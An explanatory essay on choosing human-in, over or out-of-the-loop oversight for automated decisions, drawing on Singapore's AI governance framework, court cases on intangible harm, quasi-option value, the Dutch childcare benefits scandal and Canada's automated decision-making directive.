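# Reversibility, recourse and operational feasibility in choosing human oversight of automated decisions

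## What forms can human oversight take, and what decides between them?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions that people used to make case by case, such as whether a bank grants a loan, which driver gets a fare, or whether a payment looks like money laundering. Some of the software learns from data and some applies fixed rules. Human oversight means that people watch what the system does, judge whether its output is sound, and step in when it is not.

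Designers of an automated decision system can have a person approve every decision before it takes effect, monitor the system and interrupt it as it runs, or review its results afterward. Approval is slow and takes the most staff time. Monitoring takes less, but the person has to notice an error in time to do something useful about it. Reviewing results afterward takes little staff time, but mistakes reach people before anyone has checked for them.

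Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), was early in offering companies a method for this choice. The second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* came out in Davos in January 2020. By then more than 15 organisations had adopted the framework, including the banks DBS and HSBC, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore updates model AI governance framework*.

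### Three places for the human

With a human in the loop, the system only recommends, and no decision takes effect until a human approves it. The PDPC's example is a doctor who uses AI to find possible diagnoses and treatments for an unfamiliar condition and then makes the final decision on both. This works only if the doctor knows enough to judge the system's suggestions, so the system has to provide, for example, the factors behind each suggestion and their weights.

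A human over the loop (many writers say "on the loop") monitors a system that acts by itself, and can take over or adjust it when something unexpected happens. In satellite navigation, for example, the software plans a route, and a driver who meets unforeseen congestion can change the settings mid-trip without programming the journey again.

When the human is out of the loop, the system acts by itself and no human can override a decision as the system carries it out. A shop's product recommendations usually work this way. In another of the framework's examples, airline software also runs without human override, forecasting demand and disruptions and passing the forecasts to a second program that optimises the flight schedule.

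If the human does nothing, a process that requires approval (human in the loop) stops, while a supervised process (human over the loop) continues, mistakes included. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws the same distinction in causal terms, describing the approver as a gate, without whom no decision is made, and the supervisor as a switch, who can redirect a process that runs without them. The two can be hard to tell apart because their screens may look nearly identical. A system that waits for a human to agree before acting has a gate, whereas one that acts unless the human objects within ten seconds has a switch.

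Forms of oversight apply to individual decisions rather than to whole machines. In the navigation example, the driver first approves one of several routes and only then supervises. Suade Labs, whose software produces regulatory reports for financial institutions, chose both forms for one product. It keeps a human in the loop for interpreting results, because this takes expertise and a wrong reading could cost the client a good deal. It has a human over the loop for tuning the model, because clients differ on whether they prefer false alarms or misses.

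The terms for human oversight are not settled, which matters when comparing policies. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "on the loop" means monitoring and handling exceptions, while "over the loop" means the more remote role of setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. The PDPC treats them as synonyms.

### The matrix, and a food shop

To help organisations choose, the PDPC offers a four-cell grid that rates both the probability and the severity of harm to a person or an organisation from a decision as high or low. What counts as harm depends on the industry, and could be a wrong diagnosis at a hospital or an unsuitable shirt recommendation at a clothing store. The grid does not assign a form of oversight to every cell, but humans are evidently meant to be more closely involved as the harm becomes more severe and more likely.

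The worked example is an online shop that wants to automate its food recommendations, using customers' browsing and purchase histories. The harm is a recommendation that doesn't match what the customer wants. Its severity may be low because customers still decide whether to buy, and its probability depends on how good the software is. The shop therefore chooses a human-out-of-the-loop approach and reviews that choice regularly in case the risks or social norms change.

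In this example, severity alone determines the answer. Severity is low because a human, the customer, still decides at checkout whether to buy. The answer also depends heavily on how harm is defined. A shop that counted an allergic reaction to a recommended snack as harm would place the same software in the upper half of the grid. The PDPC calls the case a simple illustration and suggests that organisations try the method on harder ones. Computer Weekly reported that DBS used the matrix on its anti-money-laundering model and put humans over the loop. The model determines which transactions are suspicious, and staff can intervene when necessary.

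Two kinds of decision can sit in the same cell of the grid and still need different oversight. Suppose a bank's software makes 100,000 decisions a month about whether to freeze money in a customer's account, and another 100,000 about whether to release a payment. Each kind goes wrong once in a thousand times, and each error deprives a customer of $500, so each produces 100 errors and $50,000 of harm a month. Staff review complaints every week and find 90 of the 100 errors of each kind. When they find a wrongly frozen account, they release the money, which leaves $5,000 wrongly frozen and some days of inconvenience for the other customers. When they find a wrongly released payment, the thief has already emptied the receiving account and gone. Reviewing afterwards is therefore a reasonable safeguard for freezing accounts but close to worthless for releasing payments, where only a check before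 the money leaves would help.

Treating reversibility separately from severity avoids circular reasoning. A designer can reasonably count reversibility as part of severity, since a loss that lasts a week is less severe than one that lasts forever. But severity then depends on whether somebody finds and corrects the error, which depends on the oversight the designer is still trying to choose.

### Footnote 4

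The PDPC warns against treating the grid as complete. It calls probability and severity "generally two of the more important factors", and footnote 4 lists others that organisations may consider. One is the nature of the harm, which may be physical or intangible (such as a loss of money, privacy, reputation or opportunity). Another is whether the harm is reversible and, "as a corollary to this", whether individuals can obtain recourse, such as having a decision reviewed or corrected, or being compensated for it. The last is whether human involvement is operationally feasible or meaningful. The first edition, from January 2019, had not made this clear, and the list of changes specifically mentions the clarification.

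"Corollary" is a slightly odd word for recourse. A right to complain does depend on having something to restore, but the bank could compensate customers for payments it cannot recover. It could also leave a reversible freeze in place for months because nobody answers customers' calls.

Feasibility differs from the footnote's other considerations because it concerns what a human overseer can do. The nature of a harm and its reversibility describe what a mistake does to somebody, so they bear on how much the decision needs a human. The need for oversight and the ability to provide it may not coincide, since a decision can be grave, permanent and much too fast for anyone to approve.

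Human involvement can also be feasible without being meaningful. A clerk who has three seconds per file can press a button, but probably can't assess the decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes meaningful oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as active involvement that improves the quality of decisions, rather than a formality.

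### Where paragraph 3.18 pulls the other way

The footnote gives two examples of infeasibility. A human in the loop would be "unfeasible" in high-speed financial trading and "impractical" for driverless vehicles. The next paragraph of the framework, 3.18, covers safety-critical systems, which surely include driverless vehicles. For these systems, the PDPC considers it prudent to ensure that a person can take control, with enough information from the system to make meaningful decisions, or can shut the system down safely where human control is not possible.

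Read strictly, the two passages are compatible. The footnote rules out a human who approves each decision, and paragraph 3.18 requires supervision by a human who can take over. An organisation can provide that supervision without having a human approve each decision.

The reasons against approval tend to count against takeover as well. If a car brakes too quickly for anyone to authorise the braking, nobody can correct it in time either. Baum and Laux give the example of emergency braking, which no human meaningfully supervises in real time, though people can adjust the sensitivity thresholds or trigger distances beforehand. A driverless vehicle may also have nobody on board who is ready to drive. Baum and Laux thus recommend human control for safety-critical systems one paragraph after doubting that a human can play much of a part in a prominent example of them.

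The obvious way to resolve this conflict is to shut the system down. The World Economic Forum's *Companion to the Model AI Governance Framework* (2020), a self-assessment guide developed with Singapore's regulators, suggests controls for the "graceful shutdown" of a system or its return to a safe state after a failure. In a safe state, the system does little or no harm while it waits for help, like a stopped vehicle or a halted trading program. Stopping a system takes much less skill and attention than steering it, so this eases the conflict considerably, but it doesn't remove it. Feasibility still matters, because the guide tells organisations to consider whether such controls are "necessary and feasible", and the approach works only if the system has a safe state it can reach in time. High-speed trading is an easier case on paper, because it is not safety-critical in the usual sense and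 so paragraph 3.18 arguably does not cover it.

### Grab, and the missing weights

The framework's best example of volume deciding the form of oversight is Grab, the Singapore ride-hailing company. Its model matches passengers with drivers, considering which trips drivers prefer and where they like to start and end their day. It makes over 5,000 allocations a minute. If a reviewer needed ten seconds for each, Grab would need over 800 reviewers working at every moment, and passengers would wait longer for their cars. Grab concluded that it was not technically feasible for humans to review each allocation, and that a poor allocation often causes little or no harm to life. It took the human out of the loop and continuously reviews the model's performance.

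Both of Grab's reasons favour the same answer, so the case offers little guidance on what to do when they conflict. If poor allocations had been deadly, the volume of 5,000 a minute would have been a reason to redesign the service rather than automate it. "Harm to life" is also a narrow measure. A driver who keeps getting bad trips loses income, and a reviewer looking at a single allocation would not see that. The PDPC notes elsewhere that some risks to individuals appear only at group level, and this looks like one of them. Reviewing the model's overall pattern is a better check on such harm than approving each allocation would have been, provided that the reviewers look at drivers' earnings as well as cancelled trips.

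The World Economic Forum's companion guide draws rules of thumb from cases like this. It suggests a human in the loop where human judgement significantly improves the decision, as with bids for commodities worth a million dollars, and a human out of the loop where a system makes thousands or millions of tiny decisions, such as forecasts of an airline's spare parts. For a human over the loop, it proposes that the system refer a case to staff when its statistical confidence falls below a threshold. The guide also adds other considerations, including staff costs, the customer's experience and the organisation's appetite for risk. Interrupting one shopper's payment, for example, matters less than stopping a company's payroll.

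The PDPC does not weight or rank the factors in footnote 4, and it describes the framework as voluntary. Two careful companies could apply the same factors to the same decision in good faith and choose different forms of oversight. The framework recommends that an organisation document its risk assessment, revisit it periodically, and be able to produce it when a customer or regulator challenges the choice.

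The legal guide Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) still lists the framework among Singapore's voluntary guidelines, but the Monetary Authority of Singapore has issued AI guidelines with supervisory expectations that financial institutions must meet by 7 October 2027, according to Compliance Week's *Singapore regulator tells financial firms to tighten AI oversight* (2026). Reversibility has also moved from the footnotes to the main text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from IMDA, the country's media and technology regulator, names it there as a factor in the risk of an AI agent's actions.

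### Before, during and after

The terms "in the loop", "over the loop" and "out of the loop" describe what a human can do about a decision as the system makes it. People can also check the system at other times, so a system with nobody in the loop can still have many people checking it.

Checks made before a decision takes effect, such as human approval, can prevent its harm altogether. People can also act earlier by setting limits, such as a maximum order size or a permitted driving area, which the system then enforces automatically. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement. The person setting the limits must judge whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough, rather than whether a particular decision is acceptable, as an approver does.

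During execution, a supervisor checks the decision and can still stop or change it if time allows. Checks afterwards include audits, reviews of sampled records and appeals. These can improve later decisions, but they help a person already harmed by a mistake only if somebody can reverse the decision or pay for the damage, so more of the checking can safely wait when a decision is easier to reverse.

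Human review is a prior check if it happens before the decision takes effect, however long after the software produces its output. If software ranks a thousand applicants on Monday, staff review the ranking on Friday and the letters go out on Saturday, the staff are checking beforehand. Computer Weekly reported that Ngee Ann Polytechnic in Singapore manually reviews the applications its admissions chatbot does not select. That review is a prior check if it happens before applicants are rejected, and closer to an automatic appeal if it happens afterwards.

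The EDPS regards real-time oversight as potentially the most consequential kind, because a human can still step in before the output takes effect, but few people who study the subject would rely on it alone. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue for at least three layers: people who correct single outputs as they appear, developers who look at aggregate behaviour over days or weeks and retrain the system, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, also covers oversight at several stages. Operators should have the authority to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal, affected people should have an accessible way to appeal, and auditors should check a sample of the decision logs, for example 10%.

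The Singapore framework allows for the same layering. The PDPC considers it reasonable to offer human review when a fully autonomous decision may materially affect a consumer. Its example of a reversible decision is a loan refusal based on a credit rating. The applicant can supply more evidence of creditworthiness, and the lender can change its decision.

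## Does it matter whether the harm is physical or intangible?

The PDPC lists the nature of the harm first in footnote 4 but does not explain how an organisation should use it. A physical harm such as a broken leg and an intangible one such as a lost career can be equally severe, and the grid already includes severity. To be useful, the distinction should help an overseer judge something else, such as how soon the harm shows, who notices it, whether money can compensate for it, or whether it falls on one person at once or on many people a little at a time.

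Damage to property counts as physical harm here, while loss of money or of equal treatment counts as intangible. American courts instead group loss of money with physical injury, which suggests that the intangible category covers different kinds of harm.

### A robot and a credit report

Suppose a warehouse robot drives into a worker. The worker knows at once, colleagues see it happen, and anyone nearby can press the emergency stop. If the injury is serious, a hospital and an insurer will soon know about it too.

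Sergio Ramirez had a quite different experience, described in the US Supreme Court's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021). Since 2002 TransUnion, one of the three big American credit reporting agencies, had sold businesses an add-on that checked customers against the Treasury Department's list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals. The software compared only first and last names. In February 2011 Ramirez and his wife had agreed a price for a Nissan Maxima when the dealership ran a credit check. A salesman told Ramirez that he was on a "terrorist list" and refused to sell him the car, so his wife bought it in her own name. The next day Ramirez asked TransUnion for his file. The copy he received did not mention the alert, although a separate letter did. He consulted a lawyer and cancelled a trip to Mexico.

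Intangible harm can happen quickly. This harm took only minutes once the dealership ran the check, but the fault behind it lasted much longer, since the add-on had been on sale for about nine years. A reviewer would have had years to check the matching rule, but could have checked Ramirez's report only for as long as a car dealer was willing to wait.

Ramirez found out about the alert only because the salesman was blunt. A landlord who saw the same alert could have let the flat to somebody else without saying why. A reviewer who opened Ramirez's file would not have seen an obvious mistake either, because the name did match and TransUnion called it only a "potential match". The fault is much easier to see across many files. The lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts over about seven months, and it is very unlikely that so many car buyers and tenants were terrorists or drug traffickers.

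Whether money can make up for a harm has little to do with whether the harm is physical. A bank that wrongly takes $500 causes an intangible harm, but it can return the money with interest and leave the customer roughly where she was. A garage can repair a dented car. But no payment can restore a lost leg or make a disclosed secret private again.

Intangible harm is more likely than physical harm to reach many people in small amounts. *Privacy Harms* (Citron and Solove, 2022) gives the example of unwanted email, where one message is a minor inconvenience but hundreds are a serious imposition. An organisation can also do a little harm to each of several million people. The PDPC's example is a popular stock recommendation algorithm. If enough investors follow it at the same time, the whole market becomes more volatile, even if each recommendation looks sensible.

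All of these are tendencies with many exceptions. A slightly excessive drug dose can damage kidneys for months before anyone notices, and a faulty trading program can lose a large amount of money in seconds.

### What a designer should do about it

Physical harm is usually quick and visible, and people are most useful in preventing such harm beforehand. If a supervisor takes one second to react, a robot moving at two metres a second will have travelled two metres. Engineers can instead limit the robot's speed, fit a sensor that cuts the power, and make sure the robot is safe when stopped. A supervisor is still useful for deciding when to restart it.

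There is usually more time to act on hidden harm, but someone has to look for it in the right place. Suppose a lender's software wrongly refuses 3% of applicants in most districts and 6% in one, and every refusal letter gives a plausible reason. If staff thoroughly re-examine 100 applications from the affected district and 100 from elsewhere, they should expect to find about six errors in the first group and three in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. With 2,000 applications from each, they should expect about 120 and 60, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

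A 10% sample of decision logs, the EDPS's example, would reach that number only after 20,000 applications from each area, which a small lender might take years to receive. The lender would do better to test the software directly by submitting pairs of invented applications that differ only in the address.

Information also has something like a safe state, which is to remain unsent. The US Supreme Court compared an alert that stayed in TransUnion's files to a defamatory letter that its writer keeps in a desk drawer. TransUnion could have held each alert until software or a clerk had compared another detail, such as a date of birth, though some customers would have waited longer at the dealership. American credit reporting law also gives consumers a right to see their files, partly so they can correct errors before a business sees them. This works only if their copy includes the alert.

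### What courts count as harm

European law does not treat intangible harm as lesser. Recital 5 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers harm that is "material or immaterial", including "physical, psychological, societal or economic harm". Recitals explain a law's purpose and create no duties by themselves, but this one at least shows that "harm" in the Act means more than physical injury.

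Article 82 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to compensation for material or non-material damage. In the leading case on non-material damage, Austria's postal company, which also trades in addresses, used an algorithm to infer which political parties people favoured from social and demographic criteria. The company linked one man to a party without his consent. It never shared this inference with anyone, but he felt offended and exposed, and he sued for €1,000.

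The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a breach of the GDPR does not by itself entitle anyone to compensation. A claimant must show that the breach caused damage, but the damage need not reach any minimum level of seriousness. According to the court's press release, *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023), a threshold would have varied with the judges applying it. National courts decide the amount of compensation.

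In *Scalable Capital* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union told a German court that damage from a data breach is not by its nature less significant than physical injury. The GDPR's recitals list physical, material and non-material damage without ranking them, and a presumption that physical injury is worse could leave some victims without full compensation. A court may still award a small sum when the harm is minor.

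In *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025), a bank's recruiter had sent a message about a job applicant's salary demands to one of the applicant's former colleagues. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted that fear or annoyance can count as damage if the applicant proves that he feels it and that the breach caused it. It also repeated an earlier ruling that an apology can be adequate compensation, particularly where nobody can restore the previous situation. In *Brillen Rottler* (March 2026), the court added that uncertainty about whether a company has processed one's data can count as damage, unless the claimant's own conduct was the main cause. The man in that case had signed up for a newsletter and then demanded to see his data, and the German court has to decide whether he did so to manufacture a claim.

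National courts are still working out how much proof of intangible harm to require. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held in November 2025 that mere loss of control over personal data is damage, after a music streaming service's user data appeared on the darknet, according to Clyde & Co's *GDPR damages after darknet publication* (2026). Freshfields (2026) reported that four months later a German higher regional court rejected a claim over unwanted marketing because the claimant had shown no concrete negative consequence. Awards can be small, and Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg GDPR judgments from EU courts in 2025* describes one of €400, which was under appeal, against the European Commission for unlawfully transferring a person's data to the United States.

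American federal courts are stricter about who may sue. In TransUnion's case the US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a plaintiff needs a concrete harm even where Congress has created a right to sue. Intangible harm can qualify if it closely resembles a harm that American courts have traditionally recognised, such as damage to reputation or disclosure of private information. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of the 8,185 people to potential creditors, and only those people could sue over the alerts.

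The Austrian claimant was in much the same position as those 6,332 people, since a company held an insulting inference about him but did not share it with anyone. European law let him seek compensation if he could prove that the inference upset him. The contrast is slightly smaller than it seems, because the 6,332 people offered no evidence that the risk of disclosure had itself hurt them.

### Harm that never reaches a court

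Citron and Solove argue that American courts systematically undercount intangible harm, because they look for a tangible, immediate injury to a particular person. A small loss is not worth a lawsuit to any one victim, even when there are many victims. The harm from a disclosure of personal data may depend on what somebody does with the data years later, possibly after the deadline for suing. Some of the harm falls on society rather than on any plaintiff.

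Regulators can take a broader view, but they have few staff. Citron and Solove cite a year in which the US communications regulator received 47,704 complaints under the law on unwanted calls and faxes and issued 23 citations, about one for every 2,000 complaints.

Their evidence is mostly case law, which shows convincingly that courts turn these claims away but not how much harm goes uncounted. They also acknowledge that judges have good reasons to hesitate. Some class actions are shakedowns that mainly pay lawyers, and even modest damages for each of several million people can bankrupt a company. A more recent taxonomy of privacy incidents, *Beyond the Legal Lens* (2025), calls their typology foundational but objects that it rests on American case law, while people experience privacy harms quite differently. If that is right, even a court that adopted the typology would miss some of the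 harm.

Lawsuits and payouts give an overseer a poor measure of how well a system works. The appeal court in TransUnion's case had approved about $4,900 for each of the 8,185 people, about $40 million in total. At the same rate, the 1,853 who could still sue over the alerts would receive about $9 million. A company that judged its software by that amount would overlook more than three quarters of the misleading alerts.

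### A bruise and a bankruptcy

Physical harm does not always call for more human control. Suppose an automatic door closes on a shopper's arm and leaves a bruise that fades within a week. Nobody would hire an attendant to approve each closing of the door, because a pressure sensor is cheaper and works better.

Now suppose a bank's software wrongly marks the owner of a small building firm as a fraudster. The bank closes his accounts, other banks see the marker and turn him away, and within two months he cannot pay his staff. He eventually clears his name, but by then he has lost the firm and the house he had pledged as security. False fraud accusations ruined families in a similar way in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Although none of the harm to him is physical, his case needed a careful human decision before the marker took effect far more than the door did.

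Serious physical harm calls for control, but not always for human control, so the assumption is wrong even if it covers only serious injuries and not bruises. An airbag that inflates at the wrong moment can badly hurt someone, but, as with emergency braking, a driver has no time to approve its deployment. The danger is a reason for engineers to test the airbag more. Radiotherapy can also cause grave physical harm, but treatment can wait, so a doctor should check and approve the dose that the software proposes.

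### How much of the factor is left

Knowing whether a harm is physical adds very little once a designer has separately rated how severe it is, how easily someone can undo it and how soon it becomes visible. A dosing program that slowly damages the kidneys of one group of patients needs somebody to compare groups over time, just as the lender's software does. A trading program that loses money by the second needs an automatic halt, like the warehouse robot.

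Those three ratings do leave out how widely the harm spreads. The PDPC's grid rates harm to an individual or an organisation, so a billing program that overcharges a million customers by $2 each would probably count as low severity, even though it takes $2 million in total. The same problem arises with physical harm, such as when route-planning software sends a little more exhaust past every house in a street. A designer should therefore count the people affected, whatever the kind of harm.

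Some people would still give bodily harm extra weight on moral grounds, because they think a person's body matters in a way that money does not. They can include that weight when they rate severity. Counting it again as a separate factor would give too much weight to minor physical harms, such as a bruise, relative to serious financial ones, such as bankruptcy.

The distinction between physical and intangible harm is most useful early on, when an organisation does not yet know how people will discover its errors. Injuries tend to produce accident reports without anyone asking, while a wrong inference in a file may produce no report. A designer who expects intangible harm should therefore plan from the start who will search for it and with what data. Once the system has run long enough to produce records of how quickly people discover its errors, those records are a better guide than the type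 of harm.

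## When can a wrong decision be undone?

People can undo most automated decisions at least partly, so sorting decisions into reversible and irreversible ones doesn't help a designer much. For example, a cloud storage company might use software to close accounts that appear to break its rules. If the software closes the wrong account, an employee can restore it in about 20 minutes, but only within 30 days, because the company then deletes the customer's files. Even a customer who gets all her files back within a week may still have missed an email offering her a job.

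To judge how reversible these closures are, the company has to know whether they can be undone, for how long and at what cost, and what harm remains afterwards. The answers can differ a lot even within one system. For example, an AI agent may be able to restore a file it deleted but not recall an email it sent.

### Deadlines and prices

Whether 30 days is long enough depends on how quickly customers notice the closure. Suppose the software wrongly closes 1,000 accounts a year, and 700 of the owners complain within 30 days. The other 300, who perhaps use the account as an archive, lose their files for good. If the company kept the files for 90 days, maybe only 50 owners would lose them. The company could then undo many more of the wrongful closures without reviewing any beforehand. But it would have to pay for more storage and hold personal data for longer than it otherwise needs to.

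Undoing a decision usually gets harder as other people start to rely on it. If a landlord's screening software wrongly rejects an applicant on Monday, a phone call the same day can fix the mistake. If someone else has signed the lease by Friday, the landlord can still correct the applicant's record just as easily, but he can give her the flat only by evicting a person who has done nothing wrong. Stock exchanges have a similar difficulty with mistaken trades, which they can cancel only under narrow conditions.

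Volume also matters, because a mistake that is easy to undo once may be practically permanent when software makes it thousands of times. If a faulty update closes 50,000 accounts overnight, restoring them at 20 minutes each takes almost 17,000 hours. The company would need about a hundred employees working full time to finish before it deletes the files. It could stop the deletion, or write a program that reopens all the accounts at once if it still knows which ones the update closed.

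### Putting things back, or paying for them

Under the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, the severity of an impact depends partly on the chance of a remedy. The Alan Turing Institute explains that this chance depends on whether the people affected can return to their previous situation or to something "equivalent".

An "equivalent" can differ somewhat from what was lost. A bank's repayment of a wrong charge with interest would count, and another flat in the same street probably would too. A cheque for lost wedding photographs would not, even if the storage company can offer nothing else.

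Compensation moves a loss from the victim to whoever caused it. That is fairer, and it gives the organisation a reason to be careful, but it doesn't restore things like lost photographs. A designer who treated compensation as undoing a decision would have to conclude that almost everything is reversible, since courts award compensation even for deaths.

A company can pay compensation without having planned for it, but it can restore an account only if it arranged, before anything went wrong, to keep a copy of the files and a record of what the software changed.

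### Why irreversibility favours waiting

In the 1970s, economists worked out why a permanent decision deserves more caution than an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would suggest. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considers the development of natural land. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) uses the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

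The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a government deciding whether to turn a forest into farmland. If the government keeps the forest for now, it can still clear it later, when it may know more about what the forest is worth, but once it clears the forest it cannot reverse the decision. Waiting lets the government act on what it learns, and economists call the value of this quasi-option value. Waiting has this value even if the government is indifferent to risk and cares only about the average result.

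The same reasoning applies to a benefits agency whose software flags a family for fraud. Suppose the probability of fraud is 0.8. Cutting the benefit saves €10,000 if the family committed fraud and costs €30,000 if it did not, counting the family's losses as well as the agency's. The agency can instead keep paying while it investigates, which costs €1,000 and shows whether there was fraud.

| Choice | Result if the fraud is real (0.8) | Result if it is not (0.2) | Average result |
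|---|---|---|---|
| Cut now, with no undo | 10 | −30 | 2 |
| Wait and learn the truth | 9 | −1 | 7 |
| Cut now, with a full undo for 2 | 10 | −2 | 7.6 |

Waiting is worth 7, because the agency still cuts the benefit when the fraud is real and avoids the loss of 30 when it isn't. Cutting at once is worth only 2 on average, but an agency that compared it only with doing nothing would still choose it, because 2 is more than zero. Henry identified this mistake. People who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible decisions too often.

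As the last row shows, if the agency can completely reverse a wrong cut at a cost of 2, cutting immediately is slightly better than waiting. The two choices are equally good when reversal costs 5. Reversibility also lowers the probability of fraud needed to justify cutting before investigating, from about 97% when reversal is impossible to 50% when it costs 2.

But a "full undo" is a demanding assumption. If the agency finds and reverses only half of its wrong cuts, cutting now is worth 4.8, and waiting is better again. If it pays wrongly accused families 30 in compensation instead of preventing their losses, cutting now remains worth only 2, because somebody still bears the loss.

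Waiting also rests on the demanding assumption that the agency will learn something. As the OECD chapter points out, delay gains nothing if it cannot reduce the uncertainty. A clerk who approves every cut that the software proposes adds the cost of 1 and prevents no errors, so the average result falls from 2 to 1. A clerk who catches half of the wrong cuts and never blocks a justified one raises the average from 2 to 4. Human approval is therefore worth having here even when it is quite imperfect, but it is worse than no approval if the clerk approves everything.

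Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, noted that Arrow and Fisher had assumed information arrives with time, regardless of what anyone decides about the land. In a benefits office, somebody usually has to look for it. Sometimes the quickest way to get information is to act. A bank that blocks a card after a strange purchase may learn within minutes whether the customer made it, because she calls to complain. When a small, easily reversed step produces the information, an organisation may do better to take that step than to hold the case for a reviewer.

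It is less certain how large the value of waiting is in practice. The OECD chapter found few estimates for environmental decisions. One study, of forests in Costa Rica, concluded that uncertainty justified keeping more forest, but that this mattered considerably less than valuing the forest's ordinary benefits correctly. An agency should probably first check whether 30 is the right figure for the harm of a wrong cut. If the true harm is 100, cutting now has an average result of −12, and the agency can reject it without calculating the value of waiting.

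### When waiting does the damage

Waiting can do permanent harm, in addition to the cost of an investigation. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has raised this objection to precautionary policies in general. In the OECD chapter's example of climate change, a government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could never recover, but the planet warms in the meantime, and that may be irreversible too.

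The argument for waiting still holds, but the objection means that an agency has to count the harm from waiting as well as the harm from acting immediately. In the fraud example, waiting is better than cutting payments immediately only if the harm from waiting is less than 6. That harm may well stay below 6 if a suspected fraudster keeps receiving money during the investigation. It could easily be higher if the software has flagged a payment about to leave a pensioner's account for a thief's.

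Requiring a human to approve every decision protects some people and harms others, depending on what happens to them while they wait. A family whose benefit cut is held for review keeps getting its money, but a new applicant for emergency support gets nothing while she waits, and after three weeks her landlord may have evicted her. This can happen even if the clerk is equally careful with both cases. The agency can't avoid choosing by waiting, because a delay amounts to a temporary refusal for the applicant.

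The more useful principle is to choose the interim position whose mistakes are easier to undo, and to keep it short. An account freeze that lasts an hour usually does almost no lasting harm, but one that lasts two months can force a business to close. An agency could pay an applicant part of her support while a clerk checks the rest.

Paying first and checking later can also harm the claimant. If the agency decides a year later that she wasn't entitled to the money, she will already have spent it on rent. The agency can recover its loss by demanding repayment, but that puts her in debt.

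### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration paid parents an allowance towards childcare costs in advance and settled the exact amount afterwards, so in principle it could correct any overpayment by asking for the money back. For more than a decade, until 2019, it wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents. A parent who had not paid a small part of their own contribution, or whose paperwork lacked a signature, might have to repay the entire allowance for the year. Many ended up owing tens of thousands of euros. Parents whom the administration accused of acting intentionally or with gross negligence could not get an ordinary payment plan.

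In one early case, the administration stopped the allowances of more than 200 families who used the same childminding agency, without first establishing what any particular family had done wrong. In 2017, about three years after the payments stopped, the National Ombudsman criticised this as disproportionately harsh.

Software was part of the problem. From 2013 the administration used a model that scored applications for risk, with nationality as one indicator, and officials examined the applications that scored highest. Their review offered little protection because they worked under an all-or-nothing reading of the law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until October 2019. Someone who checks a case against an unjust rule will mostly confirm the injustice. The rule and the hunt for fraud would probably have ruined many families even without the model.

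In December 2020, a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The state then offered recognised victims at least €30,000 each. It cancelled their debts to public bodies and paid off many of their private debts.

By then the debts were the easiest part to undo. Some parents had lost their homes or jobs, or had separated under the strain. Children had spent much of their childhood in poverty, which a payment to their parents could not undo. More than a thousand children of affected parents had been in care. Statistics Netherlands later found that comparable families had experienced such measures about as often, so the affair may not have caused those placements. Correcting a decision ten years late makes it very hard to tell which of a family's misfortunes came from the demand for repayment and which would have happened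 anyway, but a compensation scheme has to try to work this out for each family.

An official who cancelled a mistaken demand in its first month could have undone nearly all of the harm with a letter. Years later, the repair cost the state billions of euros and left much of the harm in place. The administration could cancel a debt at any time, so a designer who checked only for that power would have missed the danger of delay. A better safeguard would have been to suspend collection until someone with the authority to depart from the rule had looked at the case.

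### Canada's four levels

Canada's federal government has made reversibility part of a binding rule for its own departments. The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sorted automated decisions into four impact levels. Level I decisions would often have impacts that were "reversible and brief", and Level II decisions would often have impacts that were likely reversible and short-term. At Level III the impacts could be difficult to reverse and ongoing, and at Level IV they were "irreversible and perpetual". Software could make Level I and II decisions without direct human involvement, but a human had to make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

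Reversibility is only one of the factors that decide whether a human is in the loop. Departments find their level by filling in a questionnaire and adding up the points, and the questions cover reversibility and duration as well as matters such as the context and the data. An older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the guidance to that questionnaire, described reversibility and duration as what distinguished the levels, although the level depended on the total score even then. The May 2026 edition more accurately defines the levels by the size of the impact, from "little to no" to "very high".

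The 2026 scoring gives reversibility little influence. The questionnaire has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points. The impact questions, including those on reversibility, health, rights and economic interests, are worth 52 of those points, slightly fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A system with the maximum impact score and no other points would reach 31%, which is Level II. Real systems also score points in other areas, but permanent harm to people is not enough on its own to put a system at Level III.

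Good safeguards can also lower the level. A department that earns at least 80% of the points available for consultation and risk reduction may deduct 15% from its risk score. A system with 90 risk points would fall from 53% (Level III) to 45% (Level II). Some of those safeguards, such as a way to challenge decisions, may make mistakes easier to correct, but others, such as consulting more people during the design, do not help someone the system has already harmed.

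The Government of Canada amended the directive on 24 June 2025, according to its *Progress on AI in government*. Its November 2024 draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept reversibility in the descriptions of the levels and kept the requirement that a human make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The draft also proposed that humans be able to override the software's decisions at Levels I and II. Under the 2026 guidance, human involvement still increases with the level.

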